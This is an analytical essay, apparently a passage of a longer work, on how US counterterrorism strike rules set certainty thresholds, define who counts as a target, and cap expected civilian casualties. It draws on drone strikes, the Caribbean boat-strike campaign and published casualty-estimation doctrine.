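On its first day, the Biden administration suspended the PSP and began requiring White House approval for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It issued its own rules in October 2022 in the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (PPM). In the official notice, *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, the White House promised "rigorous standards" but did not name a level of certainty. Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook*, which relied on a press report, described a return to near certainty for both requirements.

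The text that the government partly declassified in 2023 confirms this only for the no-harm requirement. It also requires near certainty that the individual belongs to a terrorist group covered by the plan for that country, a question the PPG had not treated separately. Censors blacked out the standard for whether he is "an approved target". The PPM may therefore have required near certainty that a man belonged to al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, but less certainty that he was the commander whose name the president had approved. That would be a coherent policy, since confusing one member with another harms no civilian. But the missing words could just as well be "near certainty". An annex lists that phrase as a defined term, but censors removed the definition too.

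Trump rescinded the PPM on 30 January 2025 and restored the PSP, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for that year. In February, CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to choose whom to strike. A senior defence official told CBS News that the lower threshold and wider choice of targets could weaken terrorist groups faster, but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. The official may have meant the threshold for approving strikes rather than the threshold for evidence, so the remark does not show that anyone rewrote either certainty requirement.

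Reports from 2026 describe further delegation. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former national security personnel who said the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. *The 2026 US Counterterrorism Strategy*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that the strategy delegates strike authority to regional commanders. The White House report confirms the PSP as the governing policy only for 2025, so the PSP's status in 2026 is less certain. The country rules that accompany the restored PSP are not public.

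| Rules | Certainty that the target is present | Certainty that no civilian will be harmed | Who approves | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG, 2013 | Near certainty | Near certainty | President approves plans; agency heads approve names if all agree, otherwise the president | Areas of active hostilities; "extraordinary circumstances"; one-off presidential approval |
| PSP, 2017 | Censored; reportedly reasonable certainty | Near certainty; reportedly reasonable certainty for adult men in some countries | President for new groups and some other cases; otherwise deputies agree the principles and lower levels may approve strikes | Variations "where necessary"; defence of US or partner forces |
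| PPM, 2022 | Near certainty of group membership; standard for being the approved person censored | Near certainty | President approves country plans and names | Areas of active hostilities; self-defence; presidential variances |
| PSP, restored 2025 | As in 2017 | Near certainty in the main text; current country rules unknown | As in 2017, with more latitude for commanders | As in 2017 |

### Places and strikes outside the rules

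A president could loosen the rules for a place without changing the PPG's text by designating that place an area of active hostilities. The PPG's near-certainty requirements did not apply in such areas, and forces followed the law of war and their ordinary rules of engagement. In effect, the administration ran two classifiers in sequence. The first determined whether the strict or ordinary rules applied in a place, and the second sorted the people there.

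The Obama administration used the label in 2016 for Sirte, a Libyan city that the Islamic State group had seized. The US had reportedly carried out 420 strikes there by that autumn. In March 2017, months before he replaced the PPG, Trump approved the same exemption for parts of Somalia. Both decisions left the text of the guidance unchanged. Just Security describes the Libyan exemption as a judgement that certain areas looked more like a hot battlefield, and notes that the Obama administration had also decided not to apply the PPG to its campaign in Iraq and Syria.

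There is a reasonable case for a lower cut-off when allied troops are fighting street by street, because missing a real fighter may get some of them killed that afternoon. But the label covers every strike in the area, including one that a headquarters has planned for a week against a man who threatens nobody that day.

The PPG's unredacted text doesn't define an area of active hostilities. Biden's PPM at least required the president to decide which areas qualified and to notify the agencies in writing. Just Security cites two disasters from this period, both under the ordinary rules: a March 2019 operation in Baghuz, Syria, that may have killed up to 80 civilians, and the August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed 10.

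The strict rules also did not cover self-defence. The PPM left agencies free to use existing powers to protect US personnel or foreign partners under attack or imminent threat. Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means* reports that US officials described almost all of the military's airstrikes in Somalia under Biden as collective self-defence of Somali forces. Some looked more like air support for Somali offensives. The analysis predicted that the PPM would change little there, since such strikes needed no advance approval from the president and Biden had already authorised strikes on about a dozen al-Shabaab leaders. Most strikes in the main theatre therefore fell outside the near-certainty standard, even though it was US policy.

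According to Just Security, using an exception written into the 2017 rules counts as applying them, so officials can truthfully announce that a strike complied with presidential guidance without revealing that they had waived a requirement. To work out the effective threshold, outsiders need to know how many strikes took place under each standard, and governments rarely publish that.

### How people read "near certainty"

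Even where the strict rules applied, operators had to interpret their wording to make a decision. Just Security notes that "near certainty" has no long-established usage. "Reasonable certainty" does, but its meaning can range from something like clear and convincing evidence almost to proof beyond reasonable doubt. One commander could therefore require stronger evidence for "reasonable certainty" than another would for "near certainty."

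The best-known evidence on how widely such readings differ comes from the CIA. In 1951 its analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later led the agency's estimates office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant about a 65 percent chance of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

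Publishing a definition of a probability term does not ensure that readers will apply it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The panel defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but readers tended to give much lower figures, even when they could consult the panel's table of definitions. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range next to the words.

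*Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), the US intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, equates "nearly certain" with a probability of 95% to 99%. The visible strike rules don't adopt this definition. Even if they did, the range would still be wide for a strike threshold, because the implied weight on an innocent death rises steeply as the required probability approaches 100%.

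Kent's colleagues were judging a foreign government's intentions, and the climate readers were not experts, so neither result measures how much targeting staff disagree. People who work together on many cases may come to agree on what the phrase means. Agencies can also replace the phrase with a checklist. CBS News describes a leaked 2013 study of drone operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Planners at that time needed two independent forms of intelligence confirming that a target belonged to an approved group, and no intelligence contradicting it. An inspector can check whether a file contains two sources much more easily than whether its author was nearly certain. But the checklist would accept two weak sources and reject a single excellent one.

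The certainty required also depends on how many people must approve a strike. In the process that CBS News describes, all seven decision-makers had to approve. If six of them read "near certainty" as 90% and the seventh read it as 99%, and all saw the same evidence, a strike required 99% certainty. A commander with delegated authority applies only their own reading. Delegation can therefore lower the evidence required even if the rule's wording stays the same, and a new commander can raise or lower it again.

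### Did near certainty save lives in Pakistan?

In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to measure how the switch to the phrase affected civilian deaths in Pakistan. They used strike records that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had compiled from news reports and official statements. For each strike, they took the midpoint between the lowest and highest death tolls.

The study uses a regression discontinuity in time. This method fits one trend to the months before a policy began and another to the months after, and treats any gap between the two lines at the starting date as the policy's effect. The researchers chose July 2011 as the starting date, nearly two years before Obama announced the standard, because officials told them that the administration had phased it in early. A statistical search for breaks in the casualty data also pointed to that month.

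Researchers estimate that requiring near certainty reduced civilian deaths by about 12 a month, or 2 per strike, and raised the share of the dead who were combatants by about 20 percentage points. They conclude that the policy averted 320 civilian deaths, based on a simulation of what would have happened without it.

Civilian deaths certainly fell. The average was 11.9 a month before July 2011 and 1.7 afterwards, counting months with strikes, and disputes about individual death tolls cannot explain the drop, since even the high estimates for the later period (2.8 a month) are well below the low estimates for the earlier one (7.7). Attributing the fall to near certainty is harder. Their totals can be split at both July 2011 and the public announcement in May 2013:

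| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

Deaths per strike kept falling long after the supposed switch. Agencies may have taken time to learn the new standard, or something else, such as surveillance, may have been steadily improving. Most of the fall also came before the PPG was written, so if a certainty standard caused it, agencies were already applying that standard before the PPG recorded it.

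The statistical support is fairly weak. With the window the method selected, the p-values that allow for uncertainty in its bias correction are 0.07 for monthly deaths, 0.09 for the combatant share and 0.10 for deaths per strike. With a window of 48 months on each side, they rise to between 0.14 and 0.23, and the estimated monthly reduction shrinks to 8.5. Raman and colleagues find no jump when they analyse strikes individually, which fits poorly with their argument that the standard worked by changing decisions about individual strikes.

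The choice of date is also a problem. Searching the casualty data for the month when deaths dropped, then testing for a drop in that same month, makes a chance dip look like a policy effect. The officials' recollections give some independent support for July 2011, but they only place the change within a period of about a year. That period includes the US raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, which badly damaged relations with Pakistan and gave US officials other reasons for caution. Raman and colleagues would have preferred to compare Pakistan with a country where the standard did not change, but the data for Afghanistan, the only candidate, were too poor. They checked whether the number of strikes, combatant deaths or the weather changed abruptly at the same time, and found that none did.

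The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 351 strikes, but the table adds up to 430. The text also reports 61 months of strikes before the cut-off and 43 after, while the averages imply 51 and 53. These may be reporting errors, but they make the precise estimates hard to rely on.

Even a perfect estimate would not isolate the effect of the no-harm requirement. According to Raman and colleagues, the new standard also required positive identification, where a pattern of suspicious behaviour had previously been enough. This tightened the presence requirement and narrowed whom operators could strike. The study is moderate evidence that the changes together reduced civilian deaths in Pakistan, but it provides almost no evidence about which change was responsible. It also does not cover the places that the administration exempted, such as Sirte, where well over twice as many strikes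 were reported in a few months of 2016 as the 167 in Pakistan after July 2011.

### Complaints that the rules were too strict, and too loose

Officials from both parties have said that the strict standard goes beyond the law. When the government released the PPG in 2016, Obama's spokesman Ned Price said it gave civilians more protection than the law requires, PBS reported. The Trump White House wrote that the United States often imposes such standards on itself. A military critic sees this as a reason to relax them, because whenever the policy forbids a strike that the law allows, a dangerous person may remain at large.

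That argument is much weaker if, as Just Security argues, the law itself can require something close to certainty away from a battlefield. A president who drops the phrase would then give commanders less freedom than it seems.

A second complaint is about speed. A defence official told Air Force Times (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*) that military leaders thought the previous White House had involved itself too much in approving strikes, and that this slowed the response to time-sensitive targets. This is mostly an objection to the approval process, since an administration could let commanders approve strikes on their own and still hold them to near certainty on both requirements. But the certainty standard also causes delay, because operators often reach it by watching for longer. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely the target is to get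 away and how much the extra surveillance would show.

New America's *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) counts 126 US operations in Somalia in 2025, after the administration expanded its campaign there. A president who wanted a bigger campaign would have produced more strikes under almost any rules, so the count doesn't prove that the old process had been holding commanders back.

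Civil liberties groups think even the PPG was too weak. The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* calls Obama's safeguards "loose" and accuses the Trump administration of casting aside any meaningful constraint. Several provisions of the PPG support the groups' view. Agencies wrote their own procedures for assessing near certainty, and the president could approve exceptions. A closing clause also stated that the guidance created no right enforceable in court, so a family whose relative died in a strike could not sue on the ground that the operator had been only 70% sure.

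The rules could have required more than the law and still been too vague to enforce. A conscientious commander might have refused lawful strikes because of them, while a less careful one might have interpreted them loosely.

Thomas Bossert, who helped oversee the drafting of the 2017 rules, told the New York Times that they were grounded in American values and the law of war, and that nobody should replace them without examining their results. Biden's officials tried to examine those results in a review they expected to take 60 days. It ran far longer, partly because they struggled to get reliable figures on civilian deaths under the two policies and could not agree on whether the military's own estimates were accurate.

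## Who counted as a target

Any count of civilian deaths depends on who qualifies as a civilian, so officials can lower the count by widening the definition of a target, without getting better at telling civilians from combatants.

### The same hundred deaths under two definitions

In a hypothetical case, an agency kills 100 people near an armed group's bases, and an investigator later finds out exactly who they were.

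| Who they were | Number | Narrow definition: leaders and fighters | Wide definition: anyone who works for or deals with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Other fighters | 40 | Correct | Correct |
| Cooks, drivers and traders | 20 | False positive | Correct |
| Men with no connection | 24 | False positive | False positive |
| Women and children with no connection | 6 | False positive | False positive |
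| **Recorded false positives** | | **50** | **30** |

The share of strikes' victims recorded as mistakes falls from 50% to 30%, and the same people are dead.

Recorded misses, by contrast, rise under the wide definition. If another 2,000 cooks, drivers and traders live in the region, the definition counts them all as targets that the agency has failed to hit. The agency looks both more accurate and further from finishing its work, and an official could use either point to argue for more strikes.

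A wider definition also makes a certainty standard easier to meet. Say an analyst thinks a man is 55% likely to be a fighter, 41% likely to be a trader who deals with the group and 4% likely to be unconnected. He falls far short of a 95% standard if only fighters count as targets, but meets the same standard, at 96%, if traders count too. If the cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does, it should be higher for a class that includes traders, because missing a trader does less harm than missing a fighter.

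### From names to patterns

Early US drone strikes in Pakistan mostly targeted people the CIA could name. In 2008 the Bush administration began letting the agency carry out signature strikes, which target unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern. Becker and Shane (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* that President Obama had continued these strikes in Pakistan, against training camps and suspicious compounds in areas that militants controlled. By then, the military could also strike suspects in Yemen whose names it did not know. Officials called the strikes in Yemen "terrorist attack disruption strikes" and told the newspaper that the criteria there were tighter because they required evidence of a threat to the United States.

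With a named target, the main uncertainty is whether the man on the screen is the man on the list. In a signature strike, it is also uncertain how many of the people who fit the pattern are fighters. If analysts are 98% sure that a group of men is loading ingredients for explosives onto a truck, and 60% of the groups who do that are making bombs, the chance that these men are bomb-makers is about 59%. The other groups may be farmers with fertiliser, a possibility that worried some State Department officials at the time. Watching the truck for longer raises the 98% figure but may not change the 60%.

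Patterns also differ greatly in how much they prove. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013) judged each signature reporters had described. He thought that handling explosives for al-Qaeda could justify an attack under the law of war, but that being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity could not.

Leaked records suggest that the CIA often knew little about the people it killed. Landay (2013), in McClatchy's *Obama’s drone war kills ‘others,’ not just al Qaida leaders*, reported classified counts for the year to September 2011. Of up to 482 people killed in Pakistan, at least 265 were not senior al-Qaeda figures, and the agency had assessed them only as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists. The counts show a much wider class of targets than officials usually described in public, but they aren't evidence that these people were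 civilians. Many probably belonged to the Taliban or allied groups, which were fighting US troops across the border.

The best-documented dispute over a single strike concerns Datta Khel, where missiles killed around 40 people on 17 March 2011. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a study by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, concluded from interviews that most of them were civilians at a jirga, a community meeting, called to settle a quarrel over a chromite mine. Four members of a local Taliban group reportedly attended because the quarrel could not be settled without them. US officials insisted that the dead were militants. From the air, a large group of men including known militants could look much the same whether they were holding a jirga or a meeting of militants.

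Officials said little about signature strikes while they were going on. When someone asked John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, about them after a speech in April 2012, he replied that he had been talking about strikes on specific individuals. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA when the practice expanded, defended it in *To Keep America Safe, Embrace Drone Warfare* (2016). He denied that the strikes were indiscriminate and called the intelligence behind them "near encyclopedic". If he is right, analysts were combining a pattern with months of other evidence, and the 60% in the truck example would be much too low. Outsiders can't check, because the government has never published the patterns or how often each proved right.

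Raman and colleagues describe the Obama administration's near-certainty standard as replacing such patterns with positive identification, but strikes on unidentified people continued. In January 2015 the CIA hit an al-Qaeda compound in the Pakistani border region and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said it had identified the compound correctly and had no reason to think hostages were inside. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader, and the White House learned only afterward that he had been there.

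### Counting men as combatants

A government can also lower its recorded errors after a strike by choosing what to assume about the dead. Becker and Shane, citing several administration officials, reported that the Obama administration in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. Officials defended the method as simple logic, arguing that people found beside a senior al-Qaeda operative in a remote area are probably up to no good. One official who disliked it said that the CIA was counting corpses without really knowing whose they were.

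In the invented example, 24 of the dead were men with no connection to the group. If investigators later found proof that two of them were innocent, the method would record those two and the six women and children as civilians, for an error rate of 8%, compared with 30% even under the wide definition. The assumption lowers the recorded error rate most when nobody investigates, which is usual in places the government can't safely visit.

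The officials' reasoning is partly sound, because an unidentified man in a militant compound is more likely than most men to be a militant. But that is a reason to record the probability that he is one. If 60% of unidentified men at such compounds are militants, an estimate for 100 of them should include about 40 civilians, but the reported method would record almost none.

The administration denied the report. A White House fact sheet in 2013 stated that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that it was "not the case" that all those near a target were deemed combatants. The Director of National Intelligence repeated this in 2016. The denial rules out an automatic label for every man, but it is compatible with the presumption the newspaper had described, which evidence could overturn. Neither statement specified how much evidence was needed to classify someone as a combatant.

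The figures released with the 2016 statement covered strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015. They put combatant deaths at 2,372 to 2,581 and non-combatant deaths at 64 to 116, or about 2% to 5% of the dead. According to the government's summary, independent groups had estimated between 200 and slightly more than 900 civilian deaths. The government attributed the gap partly to its better intelligence. It may well have known things about the dead that reporters did not, but presuming that unidentified men were combatants would produce a gap in the same direction, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the published totals.

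*The Drone Papers* (2015), a collection of leaked military documents, gives some support to the New York Times account. In Operation Haymaker, a special forces campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, airstrikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The person who leaked the documents said that the military labelled the others "enemies killed in action" unless evidence emerged that they were not. Many of them may have been fighters, since this was a war zone, and the figures do not show how many were civilians. The leaker's account, if accurate, suggests that the practice was not confined to the CIA.

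Such a presumption can also loosen future decisions. Suppose that 60% of the men who fit a pattern are fighters, but 95% are recorded as fighters because investigators rarely clear anyone. An analyst who consults those records will report 95% confidence the next time the pattern appears. A strike that should have failed a near-certainty test then passes it, even though nobody has knowingly relaxed the standard.

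### Leaders and foot soldiers

Obama's 2013 rules treated named, high-value terrorists separately from other targets and restricted lethal strikes to targets that posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Trump's 2017 replacement, the PSP, removed the need to distinguish high-value targets from others. Savage and Schmitt (2017) reported in the New York Times article *Trump Poised to Drop Some Limits on Drone Strikes and Commando Raids* that the change would allow strikes on foot soldiers with no special skills or leadership role.

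If the armed conflict is real, the law of war generally allows attacks on ordinary fighters, so this widening did not by itself make civilians lawful targets. But Schmitt and Schauss's formula would have required more certainty for foot soldiers than for commanders, because killing a foot soldier achieves less. Instead, the required certainty that a target was present reportedly fell for all targets.

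### The boat strikes

Since September 2025, the US military has been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says carry drugs. The strike on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the government had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). After another strike on 5 December, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the campaign's death toll at 248 or more. Nothing on the public record shows that an AI system chooses the boats, so the campaign should be cited as evidence about the criteria officials apply rather than as a failure of a known AI system.

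Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first strike, told senators that the campaign builds on 25 years of "persona targeting", meaning strikes on particular people. The criteria seem looser than that phrase suggests. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, attended a briefing that Pentagon officials gave to members of the House of Representatives in October 2025. According to her account in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*, the officials said they did not need to positively identify the people on a boat, only to show a connection to a "designated terrorist organization" or an affiliate. She also said the link could be "as much as three hops away", according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*.

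If three hops means a contact of a contact of a contact, and each person has 40 contacts with no overlap, three hops from a single gang member would take in more than 65,000 people. Real contacts overlap, so the actual number would be smaller. Officials presumably also look at a boat's route and behaviour, so the connection is unlikely to be the only test. But in a fishing town where smugglers live, requiring a connection would exclude very few people.

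The first strike, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people, whom President Trump described that day as "positively identified" members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims of Human Trafficking* cites officials who said that the Pentagon, in later classified briefings, described one of the dead as belonging to a listed organisation and the other 10 as "affiliates". Two officials had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate. The strike produced 10 false positives if only members count as targets, and none if affiliates count too. The public and classified descriptions cannot both be right, but this doesn't prove that anyone relabelled the dead afterwards, because the order may have included affiliates from the start.

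A Pentagon admiral conceded in a briefing that some of the 11 people aboard "could be" victims of human trafficking. Several officials thought 11 was a strange number for a drug run, because extra passengers take up space and fuel. Southern Command, which oversees the campaign, told The Intercept that everyone killed was an "affiliated member" of a listed organisation who was actively transporting illicit material. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has testified that forces sometimes call off a strike because a boat does not meet the criteria or there is doubt, so some threshold exists. But officials told the Pentagon's inspector general they could not publicly disclose what determines whether a boat is destroyed or stopped by the Coast Guard, according to CP24's *‘They are murder victims’* (2026).

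The Coast Guard's records give a rough idea of how often suspicion is wrong. Between September 2024 and early October 2025, it stopped 212 boats that it suspected of carrying drugs towards the United States and found no contraband on 41 of them, or 19%. That figure may overstate the error rate for the strikes, because the military may demand more evidence to destroy a boat than the Coast Guard does to board one, and some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard. It may also understate the error rate, because a boat carrying drugs can also carry passengers who have nothing to do with the drugs. An empty boat may not even count as an error under the strike criteria. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has said that those criteria do not include the presence of drugs.

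In August, Turse reported in *Total Whitewash* (2026) that a new Pentagon report claimed no civilian deaths from the boat strikes. Three weeks later, Turse's *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (2026) counted all the dead as civilians. The same strike can have an error rate of 0% or 100% depending on whether the crews count as combatants, and better surveillance would not bring the two figures closer.

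### The legal argument over the boats

The administration says the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with the listed groups and that the people on the boats are therefore unlawful combatants. It also claims to be acting in self-defence and under the president's powers as commander in chief. In a classified opinion, the Justice Department reportedly argues that the drugs themselves are also lawful military targets because they bring in money for the groups.

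Critics reply that there is no armed conflict. Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign* notes that the government has never specified the "armed attack" it is defending against, and questions whether selling drugs for profit could amount to one. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, argues that the people on the boats are civilians who are owed due process. Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara (2026), in *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful*, describe the campaign as an expansion of military force into law enforcement. If the critics are right, the law of war does not apply, and a smuggler who threatens nobody's life is not a lawful target, even if he has been identified with certainty.

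If the conflict were real, the administration would still struggle to justify treating the crew as targets. Even Schmitt and Schauss, who take a broader view than the Red Cross of who may be attacked, write about members of organised armed groups, not everyone connected to them. The argument about revenue concerns the cargo, so it does not make the crew targets, and it is hard to reconcile with criteria that reportedly do not require any cargo. According to Jacobs, the Pentagon has also said that it could not meet the evidentiary burden to hold or try the survivors of one strike. Courts and armies have good reasons to apply different standards, but it is odd for the government to call a man a combatant, the more demanding label, when it cannot show that he is a smuggler.

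The full legal reasoning remains secret. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), a federal judge ordered the government in September 2026 to show him the opinion, after finding that the Pentagon had treated it as its effective law on the strikes. Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* that the two sides were still fighting over the opinion's release in late November.

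### Can a correct match be a false positive?

A rule might allow a strike on any boat whose skipper has been in repeated contact with a gang member. Suppose a fisherman regularly phones his cousin, who is in the gang, but does not work for the gang himself. The analysts correctly identify the phone, the man and the boat. The fisherman is a false positive if "target" means "person who works for the gang", but if it means "person who fits the pattern", the analysts have made no error, and hardly any error is possible.

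The second reading is better here, because phoning a cousin is not in itself a reason to kill a man and matters only as evidence of something else. One way to tell whether a criterion is evidence or part of the definition is to ask whether officials would still order the strike if they knew everything about the person. If they would spare the fisherman, the pattern misidentified him, and his death counts as an error even though every analyst followed the rule.

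By contrast, a courier whom a gang pays to carry cocaine is a correct hit under this test and the administration's definition, because the administration would presumably strike him even if it knew exactly who he was. Critics who call his death unlawful are objecting to the government's choice of whom to target. Better intelligence would only have made the strike more certain, so it would be misleading to call him a false positive.

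Senator Kaine has made an accusation that does not depend on this dispute. He compared the targeting criteria in the president's order with what the military had told his committee about the people it hit. He concluded that the military had killed people who did not meet those criteria, according to ABC News' *Kaine says US boat strikes likely killed people 'not involved in narcotrafficking'* (2026). Those people would be false positives even by the administration's definition. The White House answered that every strike had been against "designated narcoterrorists". The documents are classified, so the public cannot yet check either claim.

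It is unfair to hold a classifier responsible for a pattern that somebody else chose, which is a good reason to report errors in recognizing the pattern separately from errors caused by the pattern itself. In the truck example, the analysts were wrong about what they saw only 2% of the time, but about 41% of the people they selected were not bomb-makers. Quoting only the 2% would accurately describe the analysts' observations but omit the selection errors.

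## How many bystander deaths were accepted

Strikes would kill bystanders even if analysts never mistook a civilian for a fighter. A casualty limit is the number of expected bystander deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is forbidden. Unlike a tolerance for false positives, it covers people whom analysts regard as civilians and expect the strike to harm.

Often one group of staff identifies targets and another estimates civilian harm. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their instruction on estimating civilian harm in 2015, they reworded its question about identification to reflect that this was not mainly the casualty analyst's job. The division is sensible because the two tasks need different skills. But when a strike hits a home, the harm from misidentifying the target and the harm to bystanders compound each other.

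### A mistaken identity at home

Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, each containing a man it believes to be a fighter and six of his relatives. If it is right about 90 of the men and everyone in the homes dies, the strikes kill 90 fighters, 10 misidentified men and 600 relatives. The army can truthfully report that it was right about 90% of its targets, even though 610 of the 700 dead, or 87%, were civilians.

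In the ten homes where the army had the wrong man, 70 civilians and no fighters died, or seven civilians for each misidentification. If *p* is the probability that the identification is right and *n* is the number of bystanders who die, a strike kills on average (1 − *p*)(1 + *n*) civilians for no military gain, and another *pn* alongside a real target. Perfect identification would have saved 70 of the 610 civilians, compared with 600 if the army had hit the same 100 men only when they were alone.

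Bystanders also change how bad missing a fighter must be, compared with killing a civilian, for a strike to make sense at a given level of certainty. If every civilian death counts equally, a strike at 90% certainty on a man who is alone makes sense when missing a fighter is at least one-ninth as bad as killing a civilian. If the strike would also kill six relatives in the house, missing a fighter must be at least 6.8 times as bad. This ratio is (*n* + 1 − *p*)/*p*, where *n* is the number of bystanders killed and *p* is the probability that the man is a fighter.

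### How US forces estimated the harm

The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction shows how analysts who reached the fifth level of the analysis arrived at a number. For each nearby building, they calculated

estimated casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Regional commands supplied the population densities, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor was 1 if any part of the building lay within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reached it.

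Suppose an apartment block has 3,000 square feet of floor inside the hazard area, with invented densities of two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night. The estimate is 6 casualties by day and 12 by night. If the limit is 10, the commander can approve a daytime strike but must refer a nighttime strike to a superior. If the block were slightly farther away, with the same floor area entirely in the outer half of the hazard area, the night estimate would drop to 3.

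A strike whose estimate exceeded the limit needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that authority. The estimate counted people injured as well as killed, so a US limit of 10 was stricter than a limit of 10 deaths. The data behind the estimate could be poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures, which biased the results.

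Military staff chose the limit itself less systematically, often relying on their own subjective assessments, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, which covers the campaign in Syria.

### US limits since 2001

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran a Predator drone cell in 2001, traces the American limit on bystander deaths to a missed chance to kill Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader. On the first day of the Afghan war, a drone found Omar leaving his house, but a military lawyer blocked the strike because nobody could prove that the four people with him were bodyguards. Gersten told Defense Daily that Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, held a conference a few months later to agree on numbers in advance, so that lawyers would not overrule a commander who was under the limit. This is the recollection of one participant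 who dislikes casualty limits, but it suggests that the limit began as a way to permit strikes.

In the 2003 Iraq war, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, according to a New York Times report reposted by the campaign group CASI. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* gives the same limit. Garlasco recalled a limit of 29 in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, saying that planners had to seek approval if they expected 30 deaths.

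Planners may have held back strikes they expected to be rejected, so the limit could have had an effect even though every proposed strike was approved. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners had thrown out or modified many risky targets, and that forces hit 20 of the 24 to 28 targets on a high-casualty list sent to President Bush. Those figures are hard to reconcile with 50 approved strikes, unless some targets took several strikes or the 50 include targets that emerged during the fighting.

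The approval rule offered little protection against bad intelligence. US aircraft carried out 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders and killed none of them, but four of the strikes killed 42 civilians. Some of the coordinates came from satellite phones that analysts could locate only to within 100 metres. A Pentagon source told Human Rights Watch that some of these attacks were too rushed for adequate casualty estimates.

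No public document confirms the limit used in Afghanistan, and the only figure in the press comes from an unnamed retired officer. *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (Common Dreams, 2009) reported that the Obama administration was asked whether officials still had to approve strikes in Afghanistan above a set number of expected deaths, and kept its answer secret. According to the question, the limit in Iraq was 50.

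Early in the air campaign against Islamic State, planners could accept expected civilian casualties only in a few cases. From autumn 2015 they could accept up to 10 in certain areas, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), which was based on interviews with six defence officials. The number allowed depended on the target's value, and a permission might cover a single city block for a few hours. The Pentagon also let the campaign's commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, approve riskier strikes that had previously needed Central Command's approval, because targets could escape while officers waited for an answer. The change suited a new strategy of attacking the group's oil and cash, which meant hitting places where civilians worked.

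Defense Daily instead reports that the limit was zero for most targets until the end of 2016. Both accounts could be right if zero remained the default outside the exempted areas. In December 2016 the Obama administration approved a further change that let lower-level commanders authorise strikes, according to The Washington Times (2017).

Gersten, by then a senior officer in the campaign, sometimes needed a limit of 14 or 15 bystander deaths. He says General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, agreed "100 times out of 100". The Pentagon dropped casualty limits from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful.

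### The Israeli orders

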